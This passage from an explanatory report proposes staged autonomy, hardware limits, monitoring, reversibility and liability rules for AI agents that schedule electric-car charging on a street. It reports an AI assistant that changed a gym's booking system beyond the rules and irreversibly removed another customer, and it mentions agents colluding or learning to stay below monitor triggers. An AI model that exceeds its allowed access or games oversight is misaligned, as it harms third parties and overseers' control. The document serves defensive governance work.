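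The street's design can satisfy the first of these recommendations. A language model may negotiate who charges at nine, but a simple device at the transformer and a fixed component in each charger determine how much power is safe. CISA also prefers systems that send data out of the control network without giving outsiders a permanent way in, as the transformer's signal to the chargers already does.

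Guidance on AI agents in general is equally cautious. Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), advised in May that organisations introduce agents step by step and use them only for low-risk tasks. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* summarises the agency's later advice to increase autonomy only as confidence grows and safeguards mature.

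Technical standards are still at an early stage. According to CISA, current international AI standards mostly suit ordinary office computing. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that NIST, the US standards agency, began a programme in February on agents' identity, security and ability to work together. According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST plans listening sessions for finance, healthcare and education, so electricity and transport operators may have to wait for standards that fit them.

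The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* introduces a broader proposal, which the foundation published in September 2026. *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* draws on a workshop that the foundation held with the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. The workshop brought together 40 experts, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026). The memo sets out five areas for action:

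- identify agents, through standard IDs and registries;
- evaluate how they behave with other agents, including whether they collude;
- monitor them continuously, with containment that works at machine speed;
- report incidents before they spread;
- reward responsible conduct through liability, insurance and purchasing rules.

Somebody has to turn such principles into numbers for the street. CISA likewise tells operators to set thresholds but leaves the values to them, which is sensible because a load that is safe for one transformer could destroy another.

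### Three stages for the street

The operator can first let the agents give advice, then let them act within limits that make an overload impossible, and relax those limits only after the agents have built a good record. The default schedule, which keeps every car at or below the safe 4.2 kW, remains available throughout.

| Stage | What the agents may do | Conditions for moving up | Reasons for moving back |
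|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice only | Propose a schedule each evening, while the default schedule runs the chargers | 60 nights in which at least 99% of cars would have been ready and no proposal exceeded 420 kW; all attack and failure tests passed | A failed test sends the agents back to the simulator |
| 2. Fixed limits | Choose charging times, at up to 4.2 kW per car | 300 nights, including a winter, without a near miss; 300 successful tests of the transformer's signal | More than 14 late cars in a week |
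| 3. Wider limits | Use up to 7 kW per car while the transformer signals spare capacity | None; this is the highest stage | Any near miss, or more than 14 late cars in a week |

At any stage, if a charger exceeds its limit or the operator loses contact with the scheduler, the chargers switch to the default schedule at once.

A near miss is a schedule that would have overloaded the transformer if nothing had stopped it. In the second stage, the agents also submit the schedule they would follow at 7 kW. The operator can then count near misses while the 4.2 kW limit prevents an actual overload.

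The 300 nights come from comparing costs. Suppose an overload costs £6,000, and faster charging is worth £10 a night to the whole street. The wider limits are worthwhile only if an overload happens on fewer than one night in 600. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, the agents would need 1,800 nights without an overload, or almost five years, to show a rate that low from their record alone.

A separate safeguard, the transformer's signal, shortens the wait because an engineer can test it hundreds of times on a workbench. After 300 clean nights, the agents might still produce a dangerous schedule on 1% of nights, and after 300 successful tests, the signal might still fail 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both happen on 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of nights, which costs 60p a night on average.

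This estimate is wrong if one fault can cause both failures, such as a faulty update that reaches both the chargers and the signalling device. It also covers only accidents. An attacker can wait for the coldest night of the year, so the operator has to repeat the attack tests however long the record is.

The limit is set at 14 late cars a week so that bad luck rarely triggers a move back. One hundred cars make 700 charging sessions a week. If 1% are late, an average week has seven late cars, and chance alone would push the number above 14 in fewer than one week in 150. But the street-wide count can miss bad service to one household, so if the care worker's car is late three times in a month, somebody should investigate, even if every other car was ready.

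After a major software update, the operator should return the agents to advice only and repeat the tests, because the existing record is for the old version. An urgent security fix can't wait 60 nights, so the operator could install it at once and keep the chargers at 4.2 kW while testing continues. The record also applies only to the conditions in which the agents have operated. If half the households buy a second electric car, the operator should move the agents back a stage even if nothing has gone wrong.

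Gradient Institute recommends automatic circuit breakers that first slow the use of a shared resource and then stop it. It also recommends keeping the triggers secret so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. Secrecy makes sense for software that looks for collusion or tampering. But the power limits should be public, because knowing them doesn't help anyone get past them and households need to know why their cars are charging slowly.

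### What people can realistically supervise

A person can't approve every decision. If checking one household's schedule takes 30 seconds, checking the street takes 50 minutes each evening, and an operator with 1,000 such streets would need more than 800 hours of checking each evening. People should set the limits and approve each move to a higher stage. The system should move back to a lower stage automatically, because an overload could end before anyone approved the move.

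Alarms can also waste staff's attention. Suppose one evening in 200 is dangerous, and an alarm detects 99% of dangerous evenings but also goes off on 2% of safe ones. In 1,000 evenings, it would give about five real warnings and 20 false ones. Staff may start to ignore an alarm that is wrong four times out of five. CISA therefore advises operators to compare false alarms with how often the real problem occurs. Here, a second check against the transformer's own meter could remove many of the false alarms before anyone sees them.

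### Undoing mistakes and reporting them

In August 2026, an AI assistant in Australia changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes for its user earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The user had asked for a class but hadn't approved this way of getting one, and the other customer had no part in the request.

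Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, argue that ways to undo agents' actions should exist outside the agents themselves. Payments are the easiest actions to reverse on the street. The operator can hold each levy for 14 days, which also leaves time for late meter readings, and cancel it if the reading proves wrong. A schedule can change until the car starts charging. The care worker can't get back a shift she missed because her car wasn't charged, so an agent should need her confirmation before it gives up a slot she has marked as essential.

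Deals between firms' agents are harder to unwind because the other side may already have acted on them. Gradient Institute suggests that both agents state the terms in a fixed format before they commit, and that either principal then have a short period to cancel. For an evening charging slot, that period has to end well before the car is due to start charging, because a household that cancelled five minutes beforehand would leave its neighbours no time to use the slot.

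Firms can detect some failures only by sharing information. One company's bad price forecast may cause a problem in another's chargers that looks like an unexplained local fault. Gradient Institute therefore wants shared rules to require incident reports from every participant. An incident report for the street should give the time, the software version, the instructions and meter readings involved, and who lost out. It should also cover near misses, which would have cost £6,000 without the hardware limit.

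To reconstruct a chain of events, investigators need records from every firm involved. Gradient Institute suggests that each firm sign a log of its own agents' actions, with shared IDs to link the logs. A signed log can still be false, so investigators have to compare it with meter readings. Firms may also hide near misses if every report leads to a fine. The operator could waive fines for prompt reports and still fine firms that conceal a problem.

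### When several firms cause one harm

Suppose a faulty update from Firm A starts 41 cars charging at six o'clock. Another 20, which run Firm B's agents, are already due to charge then because the scheduler gave them the slot. Firm C's device at the transformer wrongly keeps signalling spare capacity. Each of the 61 cars draws 7 kW, and the overload costs £6,000.

Each car was necessary for the overload, since 60 cars would have been safe. If the firms shared the bill according to load, Firm A would pay about £4,033 and Firm B £1,967, although Firm B's agents did what they were supposed to. Firm C would pay nothing, even though a working device would have prevented the damage.

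A better rule is to charge the firms that broke their agreements. Firms A and C would share the bill in proportions that their contracts set beforehand. If every firm had kept its agreement and the transformer still overloaded, the operator should pay, because its rules were inadequate. Without an agreement on who pays, a court's division of the loss would depend on the country, the contracts and the evidence.

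Households shouldn't have to work out which firm was responsible. They could claim from the operator, which would then use the signed logs to recover the money from the firms at fault. Chan and colleagues propose linking each agent to a person or company that is accountable for the agent's actions. The link can stay private until somebody needs it for a claim.

The operator could also require manufacturers to carry insurance before it lets their agents control chargers. The policy would need to cover far more than one overload, because one bad update can affect every street where the product is in use. A manufacturer that supplies 500 streets like this one could cause £3m of damage in an evening. An insurer covering the whole sum would have good reason to charge less if the manufacturer released updates to a few streets at a time.
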